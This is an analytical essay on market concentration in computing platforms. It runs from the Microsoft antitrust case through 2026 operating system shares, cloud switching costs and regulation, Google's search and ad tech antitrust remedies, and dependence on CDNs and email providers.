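In *Technological Competition and the Structure of the Computer Industry* (1999), the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Shane Greenstein attribute changes of leadership in the industry to *divided technical leadership*, in which different firms lead in different layers of the same platform. Each firm has the skills and customers to move into a neighbouring layer, which limits what the others can demand. IBM lost control of the PC to its own suppliers in this way, after rival mainframe makers had failed for decades to dislodge it.

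Microsoft and Intel also put some pressure on each other. Microsoft made versions of Windows NT for other companies' processors, while Intel developed multimedia software that let programs do some things without Windows. In 1995 Microsoft pressed Intel to stop this work, and Intel largely did. Divided leadership gives only limited protection, because a dominant firm can sometimes persuade or force a firm in a neighbouring layer not to compete with it. The government accused Microsoft of trying to do the same to Netscape.

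In *Winners, Losers & Microsoft* (1999), Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argue that Microsoft won because its products were better and cheaper. They compared magazine reviews with market shares and found that Microsoft's Excel spreadsheet overtook Lotus 1-2-3 after reviewers began to prefer it. The low price of DOS in 1981 also fits their account. ACT, an industry group that sided with Microsoft, accepted for the sake of argument that Microsoft had a monopoly, but stressed that the company had acquired it lawfully and that the built-in browser helped users.

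Price and quality may well explain how Microsoft gained its lead, but not why rivals couldn't take it away. Someone who preferred Excel to Lotus 1-2-3 could change spreadsheets and keep their computer and other programs. Changing operating systems meant replacing many of those programs, so the success of better spreadsheets is weak evidence that a better operating system would have succeeded. The price of Windows is also inconclusive. Jackson could not determine whether Microsoft charged as much as a monopolist would, and he noted that a low price would bring in more users and so strengthen the applications barrier.

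### The remedy and what weakened Windows

In June 2000, as The Sedona Conference describes, Jackson ordered Microsoft to split into two companies, one with Windows and one with the applications, including Internet Explorer. The applications company would have had more reason to write its programs for competing systems. A year later an appeals court agreed that Microsoft had illegally maintained its monopoly, but it cancelled the break-up and took Jackson off the case, partly because he had given interviews to journalists while it was under way.

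The settlement, which another judge largely approved in 2002, left Microsoft as one company. PC makers could promote rival browsers and hide Microsoft's. The 20 largest paid for Windows on uniform terms, and Microsoft had to disclose some of the interfaces that its own programs used. These rules expired in 2011. They did not produce a new rival on the desktop, where Windows still had around 90% of the market at the end of the decade. They may have made Microsoft more cautious about obstructing newer companies such as Google, but nobody can know what it would have done without them.

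Windows lost ground mainly where its stock of applications was of little use. A company that runs a website needs only a few kinds of program and often writes some of them itself, so Linux's shortage of desktop applications mattered little. Linux was also free, and it became the usual choice for web servers. Since 2017, all of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers have run it.

On PCs, the browser eventually did much of what Microsoft had feared in 1995, though too late to help Netscape. By the mid-2000s people could read email and edit documents on websites from any computer with a modern browser.

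Developers had to write new programs for phones, because those designed for a keyboard, a mouse and a large screen did not work well on a small touchscreen. Apple opened its App Store in 2008, and the first phone with Google's Android went on sale the same year. When Windows Phone arrived in 2010, the applications barrier now worked against Microsoft. Many customers avoided Windows phones because popular apps were missing, developers didn't write those apps because there were too few customers, and Microsoft eventually abandoned the system.

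### Operating systems in 2026

The table compares the market in 1999 with those of 2026. The desktop figure for 2026 comes from StatCounter, which counts page views rather than computers, as Linuxiac's *Windows Drops Under 60% in Global Desktop OS Share* (2026) explains. The phone figures are Counterpoint Research's estimates of sales in the third quarter. The last column gives the Herfindahl-Hirschman index.

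| Market | Shares | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Intel-compatible PCs, 1999 | Windows at least 95% | over 9,000 |
| Desktop computers, June 2026 | Windows 72%, Linux 5.6%, most of the rest Apple or unidentified | over 5,200 |
| Smartphones, world, 2026 | Android 74%, Apple's iOS 21%, HarmonyOS 5% | about 5,900 |
| Smartphones, US, 2026 | iOS 54%, Android 46% | about 5,000 |
| Smartphones, mainland China, 2026 | Android 60%, HarmonyOS 22%, iOS 18% | about 4,400 |

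DoNews' *StatCounter更正6月桌面系统数据* (2026) reports that StatCounter corrected its June figure for Windows' share from 56.55% to 72% in July, because it had wrongly classed many Windows computers as "unknown". The original figure had led to headlines about a collapse. The corrected share is almost the same as the 72.3% that BornCity's *Operating system/Windows share (End of September 2025)* (2025) gives for nine months earlier.

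Linux's desktop share is growing, but the monthly figures vary a lot. StatCounter reported 8.76% in August and 6.12% in November. *LinuxPULSE* (Langner, 2026) compares three sources and finds autumn averages between 3.7% and 6.7%. Phone shares also depend on the measure. Apple sold 21% of smartphones in the third quarter, but its phones generated 31.3% of mobile web traffic from January to September, according to MobiLoud (2026).

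Every market in the table is far above the 1,800 threshold for high concentration. Microsoft no longer decides which programs most people can use, but much of that control has moved to Apple and Google. Android looks more open than Windows because Google publishes its core code and many companies make Android phones. But outside China, most of those companies need Google's app store and other services, which Google licenses separately.

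Huawei lost access to these services for its new phones in 2019, when the US government restricted its dealings with American companies. Its phone sales outside China collapsed. Inside China, where Google's app store was already unavailable, Huawei could still attract customers and developers. It built HarmonyOS, which now has a larger share of that market than iOS. A new system can therefore overcome the applications barrier, but Huawei had a huge home market where the leading system's most important services were already missing.

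Apple has more control over iPhone apps than Microsoft had over Windows programs. Netscape could let Windows users download Navigator without Microsoft's permission. An iPhone app normally needs Apple's approval, and Apple takes up to 30% of many digital sales. Regulators in the European Union and Japan have made Apple allow other app stores and browsers that use their own software to display web pages. In most other countries, Chrome and Firefox must use Apple's software on the iPhone, so Apple decides which new features a browser can offer developers.

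## Cloud computing: standard parts, large scale and the cost of leaving

A phone app needs a separate version for each operating system, but software for a website usually doesn't. Nearly every cloud provider offers Linux, which is free. Other parts of the cloud also look hard for one firm to own. The servers mostly use processors, memory and disks that anyone can buy. Much of the software is *open source*, meaning anyone may read, change and reuse its code. Providers also publish detailed guides to their programming interfaces.

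Even so, Amazon, Microsoft and Google received 61% of the $168 billion that customers spent on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Synergy Research Group estimates reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026).

### Which parts a customer can replace

Cloud companies sell two main kinds of service. *Infrastructure* services are rented processors, storage and network connections. *Platform* services, such as databases and login systems, run on that infrastructure, and the provider maintains them.

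Infrastructure is close to interchangeable. A Linux program that runs on a machine rented from Amazon will usually run on one from Google or a small hosting company with little change. Many smaller companies sell storage that accepts the same commands as Amazon's S3 service, so a customer's program may need only a new address and password to switch. All three large providers also support Kubernetes, an open-source system from Google that customers can use to start programs on many machines and restart any that fail.

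Databases are often harder to replace. Amazon offers its DynamoDB database only on its own cloud, Amazon Web Services (AWS), whereas the open-source database PostgreSQL runs on any cloud. Amazon documents DynamoDB's interface thoroughly, which helps developers use it, but to leave they would still have to rewrite every part of their program that stores or looks up data, or find a rival that had copied DynamoDB's behaviour, as IBM tried to copy that of Windows.

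Identity systems hold the rules for which employees and programs may read or change which data. A large company can have thousands of these rules, and each provider has its own format for them. A mistake in converting them could expose private data or stop a program from working. Tools for monitoring, backup and billing also differ between providers, and AWS alone has more than 200 services.

Customers choose platform services to save work. If Amazon runs the database, the customer doesn't need to employ people to repair and expand it. But the customer's staff then learn Amazon's tools, and those skills are less useful elsewhere. *Platform power in AI* (Luitse, 2024) traces how all three companies built up AI services between 2017 and 2021 on top of their own platform services and data centres.

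### Why large providers have lower costs

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) finished a long investigation of the cloud in 2025. Its *Summary of final decision* (2025) describes the barriers to entry as substantial, particularly for infrastructure. A new provider has to pay for data centres, networks and servers before it has many customers, and it can't recover most of that money if it fails. Customers also prefer providers with a wide range of services, which a newcomer can't build quickly.

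Larger providers also have lower average costs. They can pool customers whose busy hours differ, as Insull did with his power stations, and negotiate lower prices on very large equipment orders. They can also afford to design their own chips, as Amazon, Google and Microsoft all do. If a chip cost $500 million to design and saved $1,000 per server, a company buying two million servers would save $2 billion, four times the design cost. A company buying 50,000 would save only $50 million, so it would do better to use someone else's chip.

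These savings help explain why there are few large infrastructure providers, but not why a customer would stay with one that charged too much.

### Contracts, software licences and exit fees

In a *committed-spend agreement*, a customer promises to spend a minimum amount with one provider in return for a discount. Suppose a company uses $1 million of AWS services a year and has promised to pay at least $800,000. If it moves $300,000 of work to a rival, its AWS bill falls by only $200,000, so the move saves money only if the rival charges less than $200,000 for that work. But if the company's use of AWS has grown to $1.5 million, the same move cuts its bill by the full $300,000.

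When customers are growing this fast, the agreements are less of an obstacle than they look. The CMA concluded that rivals could compete profitably against them and that they did not harm competition in their current form. It reached the same conclusion about cloud credits, which let new customers use a service free for a time, but warned that larger credits could harm competition in future.

The regulator was more critical of Microsoft's software licences. Many businesses feel unable to replace Windows Server or Microsoft's SQL Server database. They can run these products on Microsoft's cloud, Azure, or on a rival's, but the rival has to pay Microsoft for them. For some products, Amazon and Google paid Microsoft more than some of Microsoft's own cloud customers did. If Azure customers pay $40 a month for a program and Amazon pays Microsoft $50 for it, Amazon can match Azure's total price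 only by charging $10 less for the machine than Azure does, even if it resells the program at cost. Economies of scale don't explain this disadvantage, because Amazon's cloud is larger than Microsoft's.

*Egress fees* are charges for moving data out of a cloud. Moving data in is normally free. The CMA called egress fees a key commercial barrier for customers who want to leave a cloud or use two together.

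### What it costs to move

In 2025, Amazon's US list price for sending data out over the internet was 9 cents a gigabyte for the first 10 terabytes in a month. It was 8.5 cents for the next 40 terabytes, 7 cents for the next 100 and 5 cents after that. (A terabyte is about 1,000 gigabytes.)

Suppose a company runs its ordering system on AWS, with 100 terabytes of data and a bill of $50,000 a month. Moving the data out in one month would cost $7,800. The system uses DynamoDB and Amazon's identity rules, so four engineers would spend six months rewriting and testing it. At $15,000 a month each, they would cost $360,000. The company would also pay for both clouds for two months in case the new system failed, adding $100,000.

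The table compares this with a film archive that has 50 times as much data but hardly any software.

| | Ordering system | Film archive |
|---|---|---|
| Data moved | 100 terabytes | 5,000 terabytes |
| Egress fee at list price | $7,800 | $253,800 |
| Engineering | $360,000 | $30,000 |
| Paying for two clouds | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Total | $467,800 | $383,800 |
| Egress fee as a share of the total | 2% | 66% |

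The engineering figures are guesses, but even if one engineer could do the work for the ordering system in two months for $30,000, the egress fee would still be the smallest item. For the archive, the fee is the largest item. The CMA's *Appendix M Egress fees analysis of customers cost scenarios* warns that comparing egress fees with customers' total cloud spending, as the regulator had done, probably understates how much the fees discourage customers from moving data-heavy work.

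The three large providers began waiving egress fees for departing customers in 2024. For the ordering system, the waiver cuts the cost of leaving by 2%. Hogg and Bulla (2026), in *Cloud Needs More than Fee Waivers to Be Competitive*, call the removal of these fees "benignly unproductive" and want lawmakers to address how large providers bundle their products.

The fees matter more to a customer who wants to keep using two clouds. If the ordering system stayed on AWS but sent 100 terabytes a month to analysis software at Google, the transfers would cost $93,600 a year at list price, and a waiver for departing customers wouldn't apply.

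AI could reduce the largest cost in the example, the engineers' time. The CMA expects AI coding agents to reduce the engineering effort of switching, at least to some degree (*Actions on cloud and business software through the UK digital markets competition*, 2026). If they cut the engineers' time by three-quarters, moving the ordering system would cost $197,800. Someone would still have to check that the orders and permissions were right. The same agents could also make it easier for developers to adopt more of one provider's own services.

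### A concentration index below the threshold

The table gives Synergy's estimates of worldwide market share. The 2025 figures come from Haranas and from Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025). The last row is the sum of the squares of the top three shares, which makes up most of the Herfindahl-Hirschman index.

| Provider | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
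| Amazon | 29% | 26% |
| Microsoft | 20% | 19% |
| Google | 13% | 16% |
| Alibaba | 4% | 4% |
| Oracle | 3% | 4% |
| Top three's contribution to the index | 1,410 | 1,293 |

Including the smaller providers brings the index for 2026 to about 1,360. That is below 1,800, the US threshold for high concentration, and below the 9,000 or more for Windows in 1999. The three leaders' combined share rose from 61% in 2023 to 63% in 2025 and is now back at 61%.

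The score is low partly because the worldwide figures include providers most Western customers would never consider. Alibaba and six other Chinese companies on Synergy's list together have about 10% of the world market, mostly from customers in China. Without them, the index rises to about 1,650.

Regional figures for infrastructure alone are higher. Amazon and Microsoft each had 30% to 40% of infrastructure services in the UK and the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein), and Google had 5% to 10%, according to ranges the CMA published in 2024. The squares of the three companies' shares add up to 1,825 (900 + 900 + 25) at the bottom of these ranges and 3,300 at the top, so this market is highly concentrated by the US standard even at the lowest shares.

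For platform services, the same three firms contribute only 525 to 1,400 points. Infrastructure is therefore the more concentrated layer, even though it is easier to replace. A small software company can write a good database but usually has to rent infrastructure to run it on, which is why the CMA thought such companies put little pressure on the infrastructure providers.

Market share is therefore moderate evidence of consolidation in Europe and weak evidence worldwide. The difficulty of switching providers is stronger evidence. A new business can choose from at least three large providers, so none of them is a bottleneck for it. But once it has built its ordering system around DynamoDB, only Amazon can supply that database, and switching to a substitute costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. Amazon could then raise the price by a few thousand dollars a month without giving the business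 a good reason to leave.

### New suppliers of AI computing

In 2026, SpaceX had 3% of the world market, and Anthropic and CoreWeave had 2% each. SpaceX and Anthropic had just entered Synergy's top ten for the first time, SpaceX after buying the AI company xAI. CoreWeave, which rents out the specialized chips that AI systems need, went from almost nothing to more than $1.5 billion in quarterly revenue in two years, according to TechInsights' *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion*.

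High capital costs don't keep everyone out, at least when customers want more computing than the existing providers can supply and investors will pay for data centres. AI training is also easier to move between providers, because a company training a model mainly needs chips, fast connections and access to its data, and may use few of a provider's databases or identity tools.

But these firms don't yet offer an ordinary business much of an alternative. The CMA found in 2025 that AI computing was not a substitute for general infrastructure and was bought mostly by a small number of AI developers. CoreWeave earned 62% of its 2024 revenue from Microsoft, itself a cloud provider. Anthropic sells access to AI models and rents much of its computing from larger cloud companies, so its 2% doesn't represent a separate set of data centres. John Dinsdale, Synergy's chief analyst, expects many of the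 newcomers to struggle to make a profit and some to merge.

AI could also strengthen the older providers. AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, argues that customers want to run AI close to their data and applications, most of which are already on AWS. He also claims that AI work brings the rest of the business with it (Haranas, 2026, *AWS Vs. Microsoft Azure Vs. Google Cloud Q3 Earnings Face-Off*). Garman has an interest in saying so, but a bank with years of records on AWS would find it simpler to analyse them there.

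### How much work actually moves

The providers deny that competition has failed. When the CMA published its decision, AWS told Computer Weekly that the decision "disregards clear evidence of robust competition". Providers also argue that cloud prices fall over time and that many customers use more than one cloud.

The CMA found that some cloud prices had risen in recent years and others had fallen. It also found that Amazon and Microsoft had for years earned returns on their cloud services substantially above their cost of capital. More recently, AWS lost market share, but its operating income rose from about 35% of revenue in the third quarter of 2025 to about 39% a year later. Weak competition could explain the increase, but so could lower costs or a shortage of computing capacity.

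Many large customers use several clouds but spend most of their money with one. A company that runs its ordering system on AWS and its email on Microsoft's cloud counts as a user of two clouds, yet it may be unable to move either system. Small and medium-sized customers rarely use more than one provider, and fewer than 1% of customers switch each year.

Some of the customers who stay may be satisfied, and the switching rate doesn't include spending on new work. Cloud spending rose from $107 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $168 billion a year later. Multiplying these totals by the companies' market shares shows that Amazon and Google each won about 21% of the additional $61 billion, and Microsoft about 17%. Google started with less than half of Amazon's share, so new spending is much more open to competition than Amazon's lead suggests.

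Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, reached a similar conclusion in its *Cloud services market study final report*. It found that providers competed mainly for customers moving to the cloud for the first time. That competition can benefit existing customers if providers charge everyone the same prices, but providers can also negotiate separately with large customers or save their best offers for new ones. Existing customers would also lose some of this protection if growth slowed.

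### The UK and EU inquiries

The CMA concluded in July 2025 that competition in the cloud was not working well. As an illustration, it calculated that prices 5% too high would cost UK customers around £500 million a year. Its inquiry group recommended that the CMA's board consider giving Amazon and Microsoft *strategic market status*, which would let the regulator impose binding rules on them.

The board chose voluntary promises instead. In March 2026, Amazon and Microsoft agreed to give UK customers who were switching at least 180 days to move their data without egress fees, even if they were leaving only one service. The two companies also promised to charge customers who use several clouds no more than the companies' own cost of transferring the data, and to provide direct connections between their data centres and those of rivals.

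Stanciuc's *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more to ease cloud* (2026) reports that by October they had cut the fees and begun to connect the data centres. The CMA then asked for easier ways to manage logins and permissions across clouds and to move systems between providers. These requests come closer to addressing the largest cost in the ordering-system example than the earlier promises did. EconoTimes' *U.K. CMA Seeks Evidence on Cloud Developers' IAM and Kubernetes Use* (2026) describes a questionnaire on these topics, due on 3 December. The CMA plans another review in spring 2027 and hasn't ruled out a full investigation of the cloud under its newer powers.

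The CMA is examining Microsoft's licences in a separate case. In October it proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status in business software, which would allow the CMA to regulate what Microsoft charges rival clouds. The CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) sets a deadline of 13 February 2027 for the final ruling.

The EU has a general law on switching cloud providers, the Data Act, whose main rules took effect in September 2025. Until January 2027, providers may charge departing customers no more than the cost of the transfer, and after that they may not charge for switching. Providers may still charge customers who use two clouds side by side for data transfers, but only at cost. The Act also requires infrastructure providers to help customers get equivalent results from their new provider. For platform services, it mainly requires open interfaces and exportable data, so a DynamoDB customer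 can take the data but still has to rewrite the program.

The EU's Digital Markets Act places stricter duties on companies it calls gatekeepers. One of its usual tests is having 45 million monthly users in the EU, which is hard to apply to a service that businesses buy under contract. In November 2025 the European Commission opened investigations into whether AWS and Azure should count as gatekeepers anyway, and on 8 December 2026 it decided that they should. *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act* cites their size, their lead of nearly two decades and the proprietary features that make switching difficult.

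*EU Names AWS and Azure Cloud Gatekeepers* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Amazon plans to challenge the decision in court and that Microsoft objects to the Commission leaving out Google. Google's recent growth partly supports Microsoft's complaint, but in 2024 its share of cloud infrastructure in the UK and the European Economic Area was at most a third of either Amazon's or Microsoft's.

Amazon and Microsoft have until June 2027 to comply with the EU's Digital Markets Act. Kirkwood (2026), in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight to Cloud*, expects the duties that matter most to be those requiring gatekeepers to let users switch between the software services they reach through the cloud and transfer their data continuously. Lawmakers wrote few of the Act's other duties with cloud services in mind, and the Commission is still investigating whether the Act is suitable for regulating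 cloud services.

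## The commercial web: open protocols and concentrated search, advertising and hosting

A business that dislikes Amazon's and Microsoft's hosting terms can put its website on a smaller company's server, or on a computer in its office, and visitors won't notice the difference. Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the web at CERN, wrote in his 1999 book *Weaving the Web* that the web was too big for any one company to dominate.

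The web's protocols have stayed open. CERN gave up its rights to the original software in 1993. Anyone may use the standards for page addresses (URLs), page requests (HTTP) and page format (HTML). Server software is free, a domain name costs around $10 a year, and nobody has to approve a new site. Microsoft didn't own these standards even when its browser was the most popular.

Yet in 2020 Google handled about 89% of general web searches in the United States, and about 95% of those on phones. An 89% share contributes more than 7,900 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, over four times the threshold for high concentration.

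### What the protocols leave out

HTTP lets a browser fetch a page whose address it already has. Someone who doesn't know the address needs an index of the web, which the standards don't provide. The standards also leave out several other things a commercial website needs.

| Job | What the open standards provide | What is missing | Large suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding pages | Addresses and links | An index that ranks pages | Google, Microsoft |
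| Recognizing users | Cookies and a login protocol | An account that many sites accept | Google, Apple, Meta |
| Earning money | An error code reserved for payments | A way to charge small sums, or buyers for advertisements | Google, Meta, Amazon |
| Surviving attacks | Very little | Spare capacity in many places | Cloudflare, Akamai, Amazon |

The designers of HTTP reserved status code 402, "Payment Required", in the 1990s but never defined how it should work. Most sites that wanted to earn money without charging readers turned to advertising, which needs someone to connect thousands of sites and advertisers.

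Logins show that filling a gap with another open standard may not be enough. Any company can run a login service using the OpenID Connect protocol, but each website chooses which services to accept. Most offer buttons for a few companies whose accounts their visitors already have, so a new login service has little to offer websites or their visitors.

### How default placement pays for itself

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta of the federal court in Washington ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text advertisements beside search results. The case centred on contracts that made Google the default search engine in Apple's Safari browser, in Firefox and on most Android phones. These contracts covered about half of all US searches, and Google paid $26.3 billion for them in 2021.

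Being the default search engine brings Google searches, which help it stay the default. Google uses data about which results people click to improve its rankings, and it uses the advertising revenue from searches to pay Apple and the other partners.

Suppose the owners of one brand of phone make a billion searches a year. Google earns $50 per thousand searches and gives the phone maker 36% of that, the share Apple received for searches in Safari, so the phone maker gets $18 million. A rival with fewer advertisers earns $30 per thousand. If it replaced Google as the default search engine, 40% of the searches would go back to Google because users prefer it. The rival would earn $18 million from the remaining 600 million searches and would have to give the phone maker all of it to match Google's offer.

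Microsoft faced roughly this problem with its search engine, Bing. Microsoft had spent nearly $100 billion on search over two decades, and Apple's head of services testified that no price it could offer would persuade Apple to switch to Bing. His testimony also helped Google, because he said Apple had chosen the best search engine.

The evidence that defaults influence which search engine people use is quite strong. In 2020 Google projected that it would lose 60% to 80% of its searches on Apple's mobile devices if Apple replaced it as the default. Bing handled about 80% of searches on Microsoft's Edge browser, where it is the default. That figure probably overstates the effect of the default alone, because people who use Edge may like Microsoft's products more than most people do.

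*Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2025), a field experiment by the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues, separates some of these causes. When the researchers made desktop users of Google choose a search engine, Bing's share rose by only 1.1 percentage points. But when they paid people to use Bing for two weeks, 33% wanted to keep using it afterwards. When they changed the default to Bing, many users didn't change it back. Most people will pick Google when asked to choose, but some do so because they haven't tried anything else.

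The experiment gives less support to the idea that click data keeps rivals out. Mehta had cited a comparison of 3.7 million different search phrases, of which Google alone had received 93% and Bing alone 4.8%. A small search engine has the least data to learn from on rare phrases. Yet Allcott and colleagues estimated that giving Microsoft all of Google's click data would raise the rate at which Bing's users click on a result only from 23.5% to 24.8%. Click data seems to give Google a modest advantage, at least over a rival as large as Bing. A new search engine with almost no users would probably gain more from the same data.

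### The search remedies

In September 2025 Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser. He banned exclusive contracts for Google's search engine, browser and AI assistant, and ordered the company to share part of its search index and some click data with qualified competitors, which could include AI companies. Google may still pay to be the default, but he later limited such contracts to one year. The remedies last six years.

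Most of the arithmetic in the phone example applies even when the payments are allowed. A rival can now bid every year, but it still has to fund the $18 million from its own smaller business.

Both sides appealed. MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the government asked the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding but reverse the decision that lets Google share search revenue with Apple and others. The states that joined the case argue that Google will otherwise be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", in a brief quoted in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. Google wants the whole verdict overturned and argues that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws", in a brief quoted in MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To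 Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026).

The Justice Department and Google asked the D.C. Circuit for a hearing in the search appeal as soon as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. Meanwhile, they disagree about how to carry out the existing order. Google complains that the government is asking for more than Judge Mehta intended, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

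### Owning the buyer's tool, the seller's tool and the exchange

Google's position in search depends on ordinary people using its search engine, while its position in advertising on other companies' websites depends on tools most readers have never heard of.

When someone opens a news site, an auction held while the page loads determines which advertisement to show. An *ad server* manages the site's advertising space, advertisers bid through buying tools, and an *ad exchange* connects the two sides. Google owns a leading product at each stage: the ad server DFP, the exchange AdX and the buying tool Google Ads, formerly AdWords. In an internal email, a Google executive compared this to a big bank owning the New York Stock Exchange.

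In April 2025 Leonie Brinkema, a federal judge in Virginia, ruled that Google had illegally monopolized the markets for ad servers and ad exchanges and tied its ad server to its exchange. The ad server, DFP, had about 91% of its market. Brinkema dismissed a third claim, about the ad networks that advertisers use.

AdX kept about a fifth of what advertisers paid, according to *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies* (Rijo, 2026). Charging less often did little to help a competing exchange. Suppose an advertiser who uses Google Ads would pay $5 to show an advertisement a thousand times, and the best offer from anyone else is $3. If the $5 bid is available only through AdX, the site receives $4 after a 20% fee. A competing exchange can pay the site $2.70 if it charges 10%, and only $3 if it charges nothing.

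Access to the many small businesses that advertised through Google Ads was therefore the bottleneck, because a site couldn't reach them as easily any other way. To get their bids in real time through AdX, the site also had to use DFP. A company with a better ad server couldn't win the site's business without access to those bids, however many other exchanges it worked with.

Owning both the ad server and the exchange, AdX, also let Google set the order of bidding. Under a policy called Last Look, AdX could see the best price from competing exchanges before its own auction ended. Suppose the best bid from a competing exchange is $3.00 and an advertiser on AdX is willing to pay $4.00. In a sealed auction, that advertiser might offer $3.50 to be safe. With Last Look, it could win by paying $3.01, and the website would receive 49 cents less. Google ended Last Look in 2019 but introduced rules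 that stopped websites from setting a higher minimum price for AdX than for other exchanges. *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026) describes evidence that Google repeatedly replaced one self-serving policy with another.

### Why Brinkema didn't order a sale

On 2 September 2026 Brinkema rejected the government's three main proposals. They would have made Google sell AdX, publish the code that chooses the winning advertisement in DFP, and sell the rest of DFP if competition didn't recover.

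Montoya, who supported a break-up, gives several of Judge Brinkema's reasons against one. Separating the products would be complicated, courts don't usually order sales in tying cases, and the government had no committed buyer. Brinkema also thought AI might threaten the whole business of display advertising on websites. The European Commission, which fined Google €2.95 billion for the same conduct in 2025, disagreed. It said only the sale of part of Google's services would solve the problem, according to Constantin (2026), in *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange*.

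Instead, Google must connect its products to its competitors' products. AdX must send real-time bids to other ad servers, and both AdX and DFP must work with Prebid, an open-source system that lets websites collect bids from many exchanges. Google Ads may not favour AdX when it bids. The Department of Justice (2026) called these requirements substantial relief and said Google had offered several of the concessions during the trial.

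By early October the two sides had filed a draft judgment that Brinkema had not yet signed. The government wanted Google to open its exchange within six months, and Google wanted 12, or up to 24 for publishers outside the United States (Rijo, 2026, *DOJ seeks 6 months, Google 12, to open its ad exchange*). The rules will last six years. The government had wanted them to last longer, 15 years according to Montoya and ten according to Rijo. The rules exclude mobile apps, video, social media and Google's main buying tool for large advertisers.

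Like the telephone unbundling rules of 1996, the order relies on a dominant company to keep cooperating with its competitors. Google could technically comply while making competitors' connections slower or less reliable, so the order provides for a monitor and a technical committee. A new owner of AdX would have had less reason to favour Google's other tools.

Gannett, the Daily Mail and other publishers are also suing Google in New York. Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'* reports that they asked the judge not to let Google's appeal delay a trial.

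### Hosting and protection from attacks

A website can run on almost any computer, but a popular site needs to load quickly for distant visitors and stay online when attackers flood it with traffic. A *content delivery network*, or CDN, keeps copies of pages in data centres around the world and filters incoming requests.

Large networks are much better at absorbing attacks. In September 2025 Cloudflare reported blocking an attack of 22.2 terabits per second, more than 2,000 times what a server with a 10-gigabit connection could receive. Few websites could afford that much spare capacity for an attack that might last under a minute. Cloudflare can share its capacity among millions of sites because attackers rarely hit them all at once, much as Insull's customers could share generators.

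Aqsa Kashaf and colleagues measured the resulting dependence on CDNs, domain-name lookup services and the authorities that issue security certificates in *Analyzing Third Party Service Dependencies in Modern Web Services* (2020). Of the 100,000 most popular websites, 89% relied on at least one outside provider whose failure could disrupt the site. The top three providers of each kind of service could affect between 50% and 70% of the sites. Some of this dependence is indirect, since a site's CDN may rely on another company to look up domain names.

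Ordinary hosting is less concentrated, and a small business with a simple website can still find many suppliers. *Hosting Industry Centralization and Consolidation* (Zembruzki et al., 2022) found that five US companies hosted a third of the domains examined. But local companies hosted most sites with national endings such as .nl, and German hosting companies did well in Austria and Switzerland, where customers speak the same language.

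On 18 November 2025 Cloudflare, which about a fifth of all websites use, failed for several hours. By its own account, a change to database permissions doubled the size of a file that its bot-detection system used. The file exceeded a limit in the software, which then crashed on machines around the world. X, ChatGPT and other services stopped working for many users. Some customers tried to route their traffic around Cloudflare, but most couldn't log in to its control panel, because the login page used a Cloudflare security check that had also failed.

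The outage shows technical dependence rather than control, since a site can usually move to another CDN in days, and large customers often use two. Cloudflare's power is clearest when a site has few alternatives. In 2017 it stopped serving the Daily Stormer, a neo-Nazi site that would have struggled to survive attacks without such protection. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, made the decision himself and then told his staff that nobody should have that power.

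### Email

Email is a harder case, because the protocol does connect competing suppliers. Anyone can run a mail server and exchange messages with users of Gmail or Outlook. This arrangement, in which independent services work together as one system, is called *federation*. It solves the problem early telephone customers had when Bell and the independents refused to connect.

Large providers handle much of the world's email. Enze Liu and colleagues, in *Who's Got Your Mail?* (2021), traced which companies ran mail for a large sample of domains and found that a handful dominated, and that their role was growing. The internet engineer Mark Nottingham, in *Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards*, attributes part of this to spam. Defences against spam have grown more complicated, which makes a mail server much more work to run, so organizations pay a specialist to do it.

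Each provider also decides which messages look like spam. The email protocol treats all servers alike, but a small provider is hurt much more than a large one when the two block each other's mail. Suppose a small provider's customers send 40% of their messages to Gmail addresses. If Gmail starts rejecting those messages, the customers can no longer email many of the people they know. Most Gmail users would never notice if the small provider rejected Gmail's messages in return.

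In 2024 Google used this position to set rules for anyone sending more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses. These senders had to prove their messages were genuine, make it easy to unsubscribe from marketing, and keep spam complaints low. The rules probably reduced fraud and unwanted mail, and Yahoo introduced similar ones at the same time. But senders had to comply even if they had no contract with Google.

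Email users nevertheless have more freedom than users of a closed service. Someone who leaves Gmail for a small provider can still write to everyone, and a business that owns its domain name can keep its addresses. But someone who gives up a gmail.com address has to tell everyone the new one, as telephone customers did before they could keep their numbers. Federation has therefore limited the large providers' control more than it has limited their market share.

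Providers can also abandon federation. Google's first chat service used XMPP, an open protocol, and let people talk to users of other services. Starting in 2013, Google replaced it with a product that dropped those connections. Nottingham notes that many of the largest services built on XMPP have never allowed outside connections.

### What standards can and can't prevent

Nottingham published his analysis in 2023 as RFC 9518, part of the series that contains the internet's technical standards, but it is his own view rather than an official position. He defines centralization as the ability of one entity or a small group to exclusively observe, control or profit from some function of the internet. He considers open standards necessary but not sufficient to avoid this, because most of the causes are economic and adopting them is voluntary.

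Some functions also need a central authority. Two people can't both own the same domain name, so somebody has to keep a single list. An international body with representatives from governments, companies and users oversees that list. Nottingham thinks such arrangements suit very limited functions and are open to capture by the companies they are supposed to govern.

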